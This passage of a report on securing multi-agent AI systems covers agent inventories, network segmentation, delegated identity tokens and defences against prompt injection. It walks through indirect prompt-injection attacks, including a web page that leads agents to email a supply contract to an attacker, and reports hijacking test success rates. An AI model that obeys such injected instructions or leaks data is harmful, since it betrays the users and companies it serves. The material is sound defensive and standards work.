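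Cloud engineers have already solved much of this problem for containers, which are small, isolated packages for running programs and may last only seconds. People approve the image that the containers start from, and the platform records each copy automatically. A company could likewise approve a template for each kind of sub-agent and have the platform record every sub-agent that starts. Unlike containers from one image, which start with the same code, two sub-agents from one template may get quite different instructions from the planner. The record would therefore need to include each sub-agent's instructions, permissions and parent.

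The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running. This can reveal an agent started outside the approved platform. It would not reveal unwise choices by the planner, because the platform would register every sub-agent the planner created. Controlling those choices would require limits on which templates the planner may use and how many sub-agents it may create.

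The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, says in its advice on securing AI systems that standard practices apply to software inventories, although it warns that AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify. It asks for inventories that include agents, keys, connections and permissions only in its advice on using AI for defence, but agents that do other work, such as paying invoices, need the same entries.

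### Configuration management

Under CM-2, an organisation records an approved configuration of its system, and under CM-4 it analyses the likely effects of a change before making it. Both controls are most useful when the configuration largely determines what the system does. If a web server misbehaves, an engineer can compare its settings with the approved ones and restore any that differ.

NIST's outline notes that small changes can greatly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and it extends the approved configuration to include the model, its software libraries and its data pipelines. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues would also track versions of prompts and guardrail rules. An agent needs all of this plus a record of its tools' descriptions and its permanent memory. Even a complete record may not explain a change in behaviour, since an agent can respond differently to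 the same prompt. If another company hosts the model, it may also update the model without the customer's involvement.

A practical fix is to test the agent's behaviour many times after each known change, and periodically in case of unknown ones. Suppose an agent makes no forbidden payments in 300 independent test runs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1% for jobs like those in the test. But at 400 disputes a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost four failures daily. The test is also a poor guide to how the agent would behave under attack, because attackers look for inputs that the test missed. For payments, a fixed limit outside the model gives better protection.

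Restoring an earlier version is also less dependable. Megas and colleagues point out that previous versions of a model may share the current one's flaw, and that creating a version that resists it can be difficult. An operator may need to remove the agent's access to a tool until a fix is available.

### Network segmentation

Boundary controls, mainly SC-7, divide a network into zones and restrict the traffic between them. An attacker who takes over a public website, for example, should not be able to reach the payroll system. These controls work well when engineers know which programs need to communicate and what normal traffic looks like.

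An agent can defeat the purpose of a security boundary using only actions the boundary permits. The Claude Code agent, for example, leaked secret keys through an ordinary address lookup. A harmful report from one agent to another also looks like normal traffic. Megas and colleagues observe that agents may try to reach networks differently from people or conventional automated programs. They recommend least privilege for agents' network access and sorting traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from conventional programs, internal traffic from AI, and external traffic.

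Sorting traffic this way would help an operator notice when a sub-agent contacts an unfamiliar address, and apply stricter rules to agents than to staff. It would not identify a harmful message sent to a permitted address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains, with strict controls on each handoff between agents, and denying agents write access to the logs. For the planner, this means running the email reader where it cannot reach the payment system. The email reader could report through a fixed form with fields for the invoice number, amount and reason, so that no free text reaches the payment agent. An attacker might still supply a false amount, but could no longer send the payment agent a paragraph of instructions.

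### Third-party components

Supply-chain controls depend on an organisation choosing a component, checking where it came from, and installing a known version. A software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a product, then helps the organisation find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend these lists for agent systems, along with a register of trusted components and an allow list of approved tools and versions.

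Tools that an agent loads while running do not fit this sequence. The agent may choose a tool minutes after someone publishes it, and the agencies warn that attackers can give malicious tools names similar to legitimate ones. A tool can also change after approval, as in the NSA's example of the server that exposed WhatsApp messages. An ordinary bill of materials might not reveal that attack, because the change was in the description that the model read.

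An allow list that covers versions would help if it treated the description as part of the tool. The agent software could store a digital fingerprint of the approved description and, if the fingerprint no longer matched, block the tool until someone had reviewed the change. This check is easy to automate and easy for an assessor to test. It doesn't protect against a tool that keeps its description but changes its behaviour on a remote server. In that case, the customer depends on the supplier's security and on the limits the customer has set on what the tool can reach.

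If a person must approve every new tool, the agent can no longer solve unexpected problems by finding tools for itself. That restriction seems reasonable for an agent with access to payments, but a research agent with no sensitive data could have more freedom if it ran in isolation. Megas and colleagues similarly recommend that, in most applications, operators restrict or isolate code that agents write or download, require approval and monitoring for it, or forbid it.

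### Controls that carry over unchanged

A large part of the catalogue needs little or no change. An agent's servers need locks, fire protection and backup power like any others. Megas and colleagues write "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" beside the outcomes for physical access, hardware inventory and maintenance, and protection of data in transit. They advise regular updates to AI software libraries but see no need for a new method. They note that corrupted data can ruin a model, and that the remedies are still encryption and backups.

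These controls can prevent serious harm. An attacker who steals an unencrypted backup has no need to trick the agent.

The same phrase is less convincing where Megas and colleagues apply it to authenticating users and services. Elsewhere in the draft, they advise giving AI systems their own traceable identities and cryptographically binding agents to their credentials. Standard methods can probably confirm which agent made a request, but the permission service in the planner example also has to determine whom the agent is acting for.

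## How can an agent prove who it is and whose authority it carries?

An agent can fairly easily prove which program it is, using the methods cloud services already use to authenticate one another. Proving whose authority it carries is harder, because that authority may have passed through several other agents. Existing standards cover part of this problem, and NIST and other bodies are working on the rest.

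### Authentication, authorisation and zero trust

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Older company networks often checked both only at the edge, so a program that got inside could reach much of the network. In a zero-trust design, the system checks both on every request, wherever in the network it comes from.

NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), divides access control between two components. A policy enforcement point in front of each resource intercepts requests and forwards the details to a policy decision point, which checks them against the organisation's rules and returns a decision. The rules can depend on the requester's identity, the state of its device and its recent behaviour.

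SP 800-207 calls for an access decision for each session. That suits a person who signs in and does a dozen things, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision on each action.

### What the existing methods prove

With OAuth, a user signs in to an authorisation server and approves a program's request for access. The server then issues an access token, a short text that the program attaches to its requests. In a common format, the JSON Web Token, the text lists what the program may do, at which service and until when. The authorisation server signs this token, and the service can check the signature without contacting that server.

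Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that agents carry such tokens across many tools and networks, and that people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs. Long-lived API keys (fixed passwords for programs) are worse because they usually also give broad access. One remedy is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the program signs each request with a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

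SPIFFE gives an identity to a workload (a running program). The supporting software checks facts such as which machine and container the program is running in before it issues the identity. The program then receives a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to store a password for it.

Token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. It is the main existing way to record that one party is acting for another.

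MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, which was optional in the 2025 versions. A server that used it had to reject any token issued for a different service and was not allowed to forward the client's token to another service. The ban on forwarding prevents some misuse, but if the server then calls a database with its own credentials, that request no longer identifies the user behind it.

| Method | What a valid credential proves | What it leaves unproved |
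|---|---|---|
| OAuth bearer token | The authorisation server granted these rights | That the program using the token is the one that received it |
| OAuth token with DPoP | The sender also holds the right key | That the user wants this particular action |
| SPIFFE identity | The program runs where and how its operator registered it | Whom it is acting for, and what it may do |
| Token exchange | The server accepted that one party acts for another | That the first party would approve of the later steps |
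| MCP authorisation | The client has a token for this server | That the tool call matches the user's request |

Kaplan also points out in *10 Agentic Identity Security Vendors* that SPIFFE doesn't preserve the authority a person has delegated. Kaplan works for a company that sells identity products, but the limitation is real. An agent system would normally need both a workload identity and OAuth.

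### A purchase through two agents

Suppose a buyer asks a planner agent to order 40 desk lamps for no more than €2,000. The planner calls a purchasing agent, which calls a payment service. With token exchange, the authority could travel like this:

1. The buyer signs in and approves the job. The authorisation server gives the planner a token whose subject is the buyer.
2. The planner sends this token back to the server as the `subject_token`, with its own credential as the `actor_token`. It names the purchasing agent as the `audience`. The server returns a new token for use with the purchasing agent.
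3. The purchasing agent does the same with the token it has received, naming the payment service as the audience and asking only for permission to pay.
4. The payment service receives the final token.

The contents of that final token, with simplified names, might be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "buyer-17",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796378400,
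  "exp": 1796378700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorisation server, and the subject (`sub`) is the buyer. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and the token expires five minutes after the server issues it. The `act` field identifies the current actor, the purchasing agent, and the nested `act` field identifies the previous actor, the planner. After checking the signature, audience, expiry time and scope, the payment service can record that the purchasing agent paid on behalf of buyer 17, at the planner's request.

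Under RFC 8693, the service may consider only the subject and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in this history are listed for information. If the company has just found a fault in the planner, the payment service can see that the planner took part but should not refuse the payment for that reason. The authorisation server has to apply such a rule earlier, when an agent asks for a token exchange.

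The token also contains no information about desk lamps, because a scope such as `payments:create` identifies only a general type of action. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, can add an amount, a vendor and an order number if the payment service supports the extension.

### Impersonation and delegation

The `act` field makes this delegation, because the payment service can identify the agents as well as buyer 17. Without the field, the same token would allow impersonation. The service could identify only the buyer, and its log would show a payment by the buyer. RFC 8693 permits both delegation and impersonation.

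Impersonation is convenient because older services need no changes. But an investigator cannot tell the buyer's own payments from the agent's, and the service cannot set a lower limit for agents than for people. Delegation makes both possible, but only if every service reads the extra `act` field. A service that ignores it will treat the token as the buyer's own.

Many organisations use a cruder form of impersonation. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, or run agents on their computers under their own user accounts. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that online shops' existing bot detectors try to block automation and cannot confirm that a customer has authorised a particular bot. The coalition wants agents to be able to authenticate on a person's behalf without using that person's main credentials.

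### How permission should shrink

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. In set notation, the effective permission is U ∩ A ∩ T, where U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do and T is what the task requires. For the lamps, the sets might look like this:

| Action | Buyer | Purchasing agent | Task | Effective permission |
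|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved vendor | Up to €10,000 | Up to €5,000 | Up to €2,000 | Up to €2,000 |
| Add a new vendor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read old contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Issue a refund | No | Yes | No | No |

The refund row shows how the rule guards against a confused deputy. The agent may issue refunds when it works for the accounts department, but the buyer can't use that permission through the agent.

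An agent should never pass on more permission than it has. Token exchange does not guarantee this, because RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server decide the new token's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a stricter design in which each delegation adds a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, and permissions can only narrow.

Narrowing does not require the planner to be able to make payments itself. The planner's token may list payment among its scopes, but its audience is the purchasing agent, so the payment service should reject it. The server that exchanges tokens must also refuse to let the planner trade this token for a payment token of its own.

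However, a limit in each token does not limit the total. If the purchasing agent obtains ten tokens that each allow €2,000, it could spend €20,000 without exceeding the limit in any token. The tokens need a shared job number, and the payment service or the authorisation server must keep a running total for that job.

The formula is also unclear when an agent works for several people at once. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that this can happen within a single task. Suppose the purchasing agent combines orders from two departments to get a discount. Limiting it to the permissions both buyers share might prevent it from reading either department's budget, but giving it all the permissions either buyer has might let each department learn the other's prices. The safest approach is probably to keep each buyer's data in a separate sub-agent and combine only the quantities.

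### Work at NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of security designs from commercial products. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed such a project for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They suggested five areas of work: telling agents apart from people, managing agents' rights, linking agents to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking the origin of the prompts and data that influence them. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with an example built in NCCoE's laboratories.

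The paper is a draft and consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, they are considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which can update permissions in response to events. They limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

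The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By mid-November, NCCoE had published a summary of them and was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with no closing date. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts. In the August post, it promised that the next would cover the principles behind durable agent identity, and on 27 October Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The tenets are advice, not a NIST standard. A company that wants a tested design to copy will have to wait for the practice guide.

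Other parts of the US government are also at an early stage with agent identity. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The IETF and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, are extending the underlying protocols. The status information below comes from NIST's August post, except for the dates of the two finished IETF standards.

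| Specification | Body | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession | IETF | Tie a token to a key | Standard since 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | Request detailed permissions | Standard since 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF | Carry the authorisation context through a chain of calls | In development |
| WIMSE | IETF | Identify workloads that work across several systems | Emerging |
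| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF | Use a company sign-in to get access to another application | Emerging |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | OpenID Foundation | Let services query an outside policy decision point in a standard way | Specification available |

None of these is specific to AI agents, which fits NIST's view that agent identity should build on existing standards. The OpenID Foundation's work on agents has so far produced analysis of the problems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), the foundation's October white paper, covers agents that delegate to other agents, agents that act for several users, and authority that must last after the user goes offline. In its reply to NIST, a community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) observed that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. The example token, for instance,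 is useless if the payment service cannot read half its fields.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus across industry filings to NIST that the agency's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies asked for unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed.

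### One identity for a changing program

Workload identity relies on a program staying much the same for as long as it keeps the same name. An ordinary payment service changes when its owner installs a new version, but the purchasing agent can change whenever it receives new instructions, saves a note to memory or connects to a tool. Its certificate stays valid through all of these changes. If the company registers only the container, two sub-agents in it with different instructions get the same SPIFFE identity.

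Booth and colleagues ask whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A fixed identity gives investigators a continuous history, but it hides changes in what the agent is doing. A new identity for each task makes it easy to limit and withdraw access, but it produces thousands of names that mean little to a person reading the logs. One could combine them by giving the approved template a lasting identity and each sub-agent a temporary one.

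Either approach fails if agents share keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share among agents. If an attacker steals a key that ten agents share, investigators can't tell from the logs which agent leaked it, and cancelling the key stops all ten. The agencies want each agent to have its own keys, and both sides of every connection to authenticate with certificates (mutual TLS).

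Mutual TLS confirms who is at each end of a connection, but it does not leave a signed copy of each message that could convince a third party. The agencies therefore go too far in saying that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. For payments, the purchasing agent should also sign the order.

### Permission that changes during the task

OAuth works best when the program knows what to ask for at the start. In the lamp order, the planner might start with permission to pay an approved vendor, then find that only an unapproved vendor has 40 lamps. It could ask the buyer for more authority, but frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, which NIST compares to attacks that flood a person with sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. NIST mentions one possible solution, "flight plans", in which the user approves a course of action in advance.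 A flight plan for the lamps could allow two named alternative vendors and require a new approval for any other.

Another risk comes from elicitation, an MCP feature for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent might use it to get the user's password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a busy buyer may not know that.

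An agent can also lose permissions during a task. In the customer support example from the Five Eyes guide, an attacker could use old approvals because the system checked permissions only at start-up. A signed token creates a milder version of the same problem, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires, even if the company has withdrawn the permission.

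The token's lifetime determines how much harm this can do. Suppose the purchasing agent makes one payment every ten seconds, and the company withdraws the buyer's authority five minutes after issuing a one-hour token. The agent could make another 330 payments in the remaining 55 minutes. With a five-minute token, it could make at most 30. The payment service could instead check every payment with the authorisation server, so a withdrawal would take effect almost immediately. But the service would then depend on that server, and someone must decide whether payments stop when it is down. Stopping them seems the better choice. A token that is a few minutes out of date does little harm if the agent is only looking up the price of a lamp.

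### Revoking sub-agents

Revoking access is harder in a delegation chain because cancelling one token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. RFC 8693 treats each token exchange as a one-time event and lets implementers decide whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one.

The lamp order uses three tokens in a row. If each lasts five minutes and the server checks only that the old token has not expired, payments could continue for nearly 15 minutes after the company withdraws the buyer's authority. This could happen if the withdrawal comes just after the planner receives its token, and the planner and then the purchasing agent each exchange their token for a new one just before it expires. In general, n tokens that each last L minutes can extend the authority by up to n × L minutes.

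Two rules shorten this. No new token should outlast the token it came from, which brings the maximum back to five minutes. The server should also check at each exchange whether the original approval still stands, so it needs a record of which grants led to which tokens. Sub-agents may continue working with data they already have after their tokens are stopped, so the agent software has to shut them down separately.

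### Chains that cross organisations

In the example so far, one company runs the authorisation server and both agents. If the payment service belongs to a bank, the bank has to decide whether to trust the company's server and the claims it issues about the company's agents. The name "purchasing-agent" means nothing to the bank unless the company explains what that agent may do. The company may also want to keep the names and structure of its internal agents out of the token.

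Some proposals aim to make outside agents easier to recognise. One, listed by the Technology Policy Institute, is a GoDaddy name service that ties agents to domain names. This could help a bank find out which organisation is behind an agent, but not whether a particular buyer approved a particular payment. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

With the design the Cloud Security Alliance describes, the bank could check every delegation in the chain without consulting a registry. This is useful when the companies share no identity system, and the bank could keep checking delegations if the company's server failed. But an offline check cannot show that the company has just cancelled a delegation. The bank would have to rely on short expiry times or check online for cancellations, and for a large payment it should probably check online.

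### A valid token for someone else's goal

All these methods can work correctly while the agent pursues the wrong goal. Suppose hidden text on a vendor's web page causes the purchasing agent to buy €1,900 worth of lamps that nobody wanted. The vendor is on the approved list, the token names the right buyer and agents, the signatures are genuine, and the amount is below the limit.

The intersection rule would have blocked a direct request from the attacker, who has no permission to spend the company's money. But here the attacker's words arrive in a page that the agent reads for the buyer, so U is still the buyer's permission. The limits still keep the loss below €2,000. In 2020, SP 800-207 similarly warned that attackers might induce software agents that help run a network to do things the attackers could not do themselves.

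A commenter on NIST's August post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a hijacked agent could make up a plausible one. Their suggestion to track where an agent's prompts and data come from seems more useful, because the agent software can keep that record without relying on the model. The payment service could then require the buyer's approval for any order the agent placed after reading an outside web page.

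## Can an agent be contained when the data it reads can instruct it?

Operators can contain an agent to a useful degree, but only with controls outside the model. Developers have made models much harder to fool since 2024, but determined testers still succeed some of the time. The strongest defences limit what the model can do if it is fooled, though these limits also prevent some useful work.

### Why input validation works for ordinary programs

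An ordinary program accepts input in a fixed grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are valid and what each part means. If a web form lets a supplier look up an invoice, the programmer can require the invoice number to be two letters followed by six digits and reject everything else. Other fields, such as the supplier's name, need free text. With a parameterised query, the database works out the structure of the command with an empty slot for the name, then fills the slot, so nothing the supplier types there can change what the command does.

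A language model has no separate slot for data, because it receives instructions and outside data as one text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the model processes the markers as more text, and training makes it likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because the same kind of sentence can be harmless or harmful. An agent that answers suppliers should act on "please resend our invoice" but not on a request in the same email for another supplier's invoice. Both requests are polite and have the same grammar, but the supplier is only allowed to ask for its own invoice.

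Validation still works on the model's output. The model requests tools in a fixed format, so the harness can check the recipient, the amount and the file before it carries out a request.

### From one agent's web page to another agent's tool call

An attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker's text reaches the agent through content it retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible carriers. In a multi-agent system, one agent may read the text and another may do the damage.

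Suppose a planner is arranging a delivery with two other agents. A research agent can read the web but cannot send anything. A mail agent can send files but never visits the web. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker edits a haulage company's web page so that emailing a copy of the supply contract to a certain address looks like a normal part of booking.
2. The research agent reads the page and reports the booking steps, including the false one.
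3. The harness adds this report to the planner's input, where it looks like the findings of a trusted colleague.
4. The planner tells the mail agent to send the contract to that address.
5. The mail agent requests its email tool. The harness confirms that this agent may send contracts, and the tool sends the file.

The mail agent received an ordinary instruction from its usual source and never read the web page. Each agent had reasonable permissions for its job. The attacker may not have hijacked the research agent in the usual sense, since an accurate summary of the page would include the false step. A test of the research agent alone could therefore miss the attack.

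Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that each tool an agent can use gives attackers another way in, and that a job with many steps gives them several points at which to insert instructions. It said it based its list of threats on its own research and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), not on observed incidents. It thought most criminals still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, but expected this to change. According to VentureBeat, researchers at the security company PromptArmor had already found a way to steal users' confidential files with a hidden prompt, days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork.

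### How NIST classifies these attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current classification of attacks on AI. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and describes possible defences against them and the limits of those defences. For generative AI, it covers supply-chain attacks, misuse, direct prompt injection (by the user), indirect prompt injection and the security of agents.

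In the November 2026 draft, Hamin, Vassilev and three others keep this general hierarchy but make agents the main subject. NIST intends the new index of attacks on agents to let people refer to individual attacks precisely. It expects the classification to inform later standards and practice guides.

The index matters because NIST's control overlays will start from the classification, and an attack on agents that lacked its own entry would be easy to leave out. However, Anthropic pointed out that the classification's 2025 edition excludes failures that come from design flaws instead of attackers, so it doesn't cover an agent that causes harm with no attacker involved.

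### Hijacking tests since 2025

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early set of agent-hijacking tests. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agents ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

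The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against this model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for the same model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, an increase that comes entirely from better attacks. The team developed the new attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on other tasks. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target's set-up.

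CAISI added more harmful tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with these too.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. This result alone doesn't show how weak the models were. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about two successes per model.

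Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. Running a team of agents on different models may therefore protect them less than a company hopes, because an attacker could develop an attack against the most resistant model and have a good chance of hijacking the others with it.

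Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In coding tests, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Anthropic's figures by Digital Applied (2026). On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

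The 81% and 0.41% results came from different tasks and attacks, so the drop between them does not measure progress since 2025. Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved. But testers have taken up CAISI's main lesson, that old attacks make a new model look safer than it is. Anthropic now tests its models against adaptive attackers and runs a live bug bounty, and Salbego used an adaptive method to compare 14 models.

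### Why a low rate is not a boundary

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

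Making a model ten times as resistant therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps more when each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, or is likely to raise an alarm, than when the attacker can send emails automatically. Text on a public web page gives the attacker another attempt each time an agent reads it, with no further work. A parameterised query gives a different kind of protection, because repeated attempts to insert a command are no more likely to succeed than a single one.

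Real attempts are often not independent. CAISI repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on each attempt, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Repetition evidently helped much less with some tasks than with others. An attacker who changes the wording each time might do better.

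Digital Applied reports 200 attempts per scenario for the coding tests but doesn't say whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and they are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure. A company comparing models should find out which of these each published rate measures.

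NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Updates can stop known attacks, but attackers can try again after each update.

### Filters and model training

A filter, often itself a model, scans text before the main model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers can also train the main model on many examples of injection so that it learns to ignore injected instructions. Both defences are attractive because neither requires changes to the agent's job or tools.

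Filters can make an agent less useful by raising false alarms. AgentDojo (2024) tested a detector on a GPT-4o agent and found that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 58% to 8%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack present also fell, from 69% to 41%. Newer filters are probably more accurate, but attacks are rare in most inboxes, so even an accurate filter can block more legitimate emails than attacks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other emails. It would stop nine attacks, miss one, and block about 100 legitimate emails.

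Anthropic accepts a similar drawback in filters that serve a different purpose, which is to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that these filters still block some harmless requests.

The drawbacks of training are less obvious, and the 2026 results suggest that it can achieve a lot. But whether the agent follows a malicious instruction still depends on the model, and in the delivery example there may be few signs of an attack for the model to detect. The false booking step contains no suspicious commands, and some real haulage companies ask for documents.

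### Separating planning from reading

Another approach is to decide the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, usually as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns the values the plan needs. The harness then carries out the plan, so an attacker's text can change a value but cannot add a step.

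In the delivery example, the plan might be to get each company's price and earliest date, choose the cheapest that can deliver by Friday, and request a booking. The false web page could change the price or the date, but it could not cause the mail agent to send the contract, because the plan contained no such step. This works only if the research agent's report goes into the slots for price and date, and the planner does not read it as free text and then make a new plan.

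CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, shows roughly how much this reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while guaranteeing that untrusted data could not change the steps of the program. An undefended system solved 84%. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable for an agent with access to contracts or payments. The loss would probably be greater for a general assistant, because people often want an assistant to read something and then decide what to do. For example, it is hard to plan how to "deal with the requests in this email" without reading the email.

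The guarantee also doesn't cover false data. If the attacker sets a false price of €1, the plan will choose the attacker's company, even though every step is one the user wanted.

### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions to allow. One label might record whether the data came from a trusted source, and another might record who may see it. Anything an agent produces from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive labels among them. Each tool has a rule about which labels it accepts, and the harness checks that rule regardless of the model's output.

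With labels, the haulage company's page would enter the system as untrusted. The research agent's report and the planner's instruction to the mail agent would be untrusted too. The email tool could have a rule against sending confidential files to an address that came from an untrusted source. The harness would then block the email, even though all three agents had accepted the false step.

Every message between agents must carry the labels. A harness that labelled the web page but treated the research agent's report as new, trusted text would lose the protection at the first handoff. Having the harness keep the labels is safer, because a fooled agent might mislabel its own output.

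The main drawback is that labels spread. Once a planner has read one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards may be untrusted, and the harness may block harmless actions. Designers can reduce this by keeping untrusted text in a sealed variable that the planner can pass on but not read. They can also let a person approve exceptions. If 5% of the company's 400 daily invoice disputes need approval, one employee could make those 20 decisions with some care. At 50%, there would be 200, and consent fatigue would set in.

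CaMeL uses both a fixed plan and labels of this kind, so its seven-point loss is the combined effect of the two defences. The loss from labels alone depends heavily on the rules. A rule that only stops confidential files from going to unknown addresses would rarely interfere with ordinary work, while a ban on every action based on outside text would make a supplier-support agent useless.

### The Agent Control Standard

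The agent's software needs a place to enforce rules like these. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. Steve Wilson, a member of the project's board, argued in the announcement for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable limits on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

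The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines the hooks that an agent platform should provide. Hooks are points in the agent's work where outside software can intervene. The standard also defines how safety policies can work through those hooks, so that a company can write a policy once and apply it on different platforms.

Under the text proposed for version 0.1.0 of the *Agent Control Standard*, the platform sends a message to a separate "Guardian Agent" at set points called hooks. The Guardian Agent returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. Every implementation must have hooks for the start and end of a session, an incoming message or other trigger, each tool request, each tool result and the agent's response. It must also keep a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, which makes tampering easier to detect.

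The standard defines where a decision is made but doesn't guarantee a good one. A Guardian could set a firm limit by applying fixed rules, but one that used another model to check whether an action looked safe would be one more filter. The standard is also at an early stage. The *Agent Control Standard* project's roadmap defers built-in support for "deny" and "modify" until version 3, both in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

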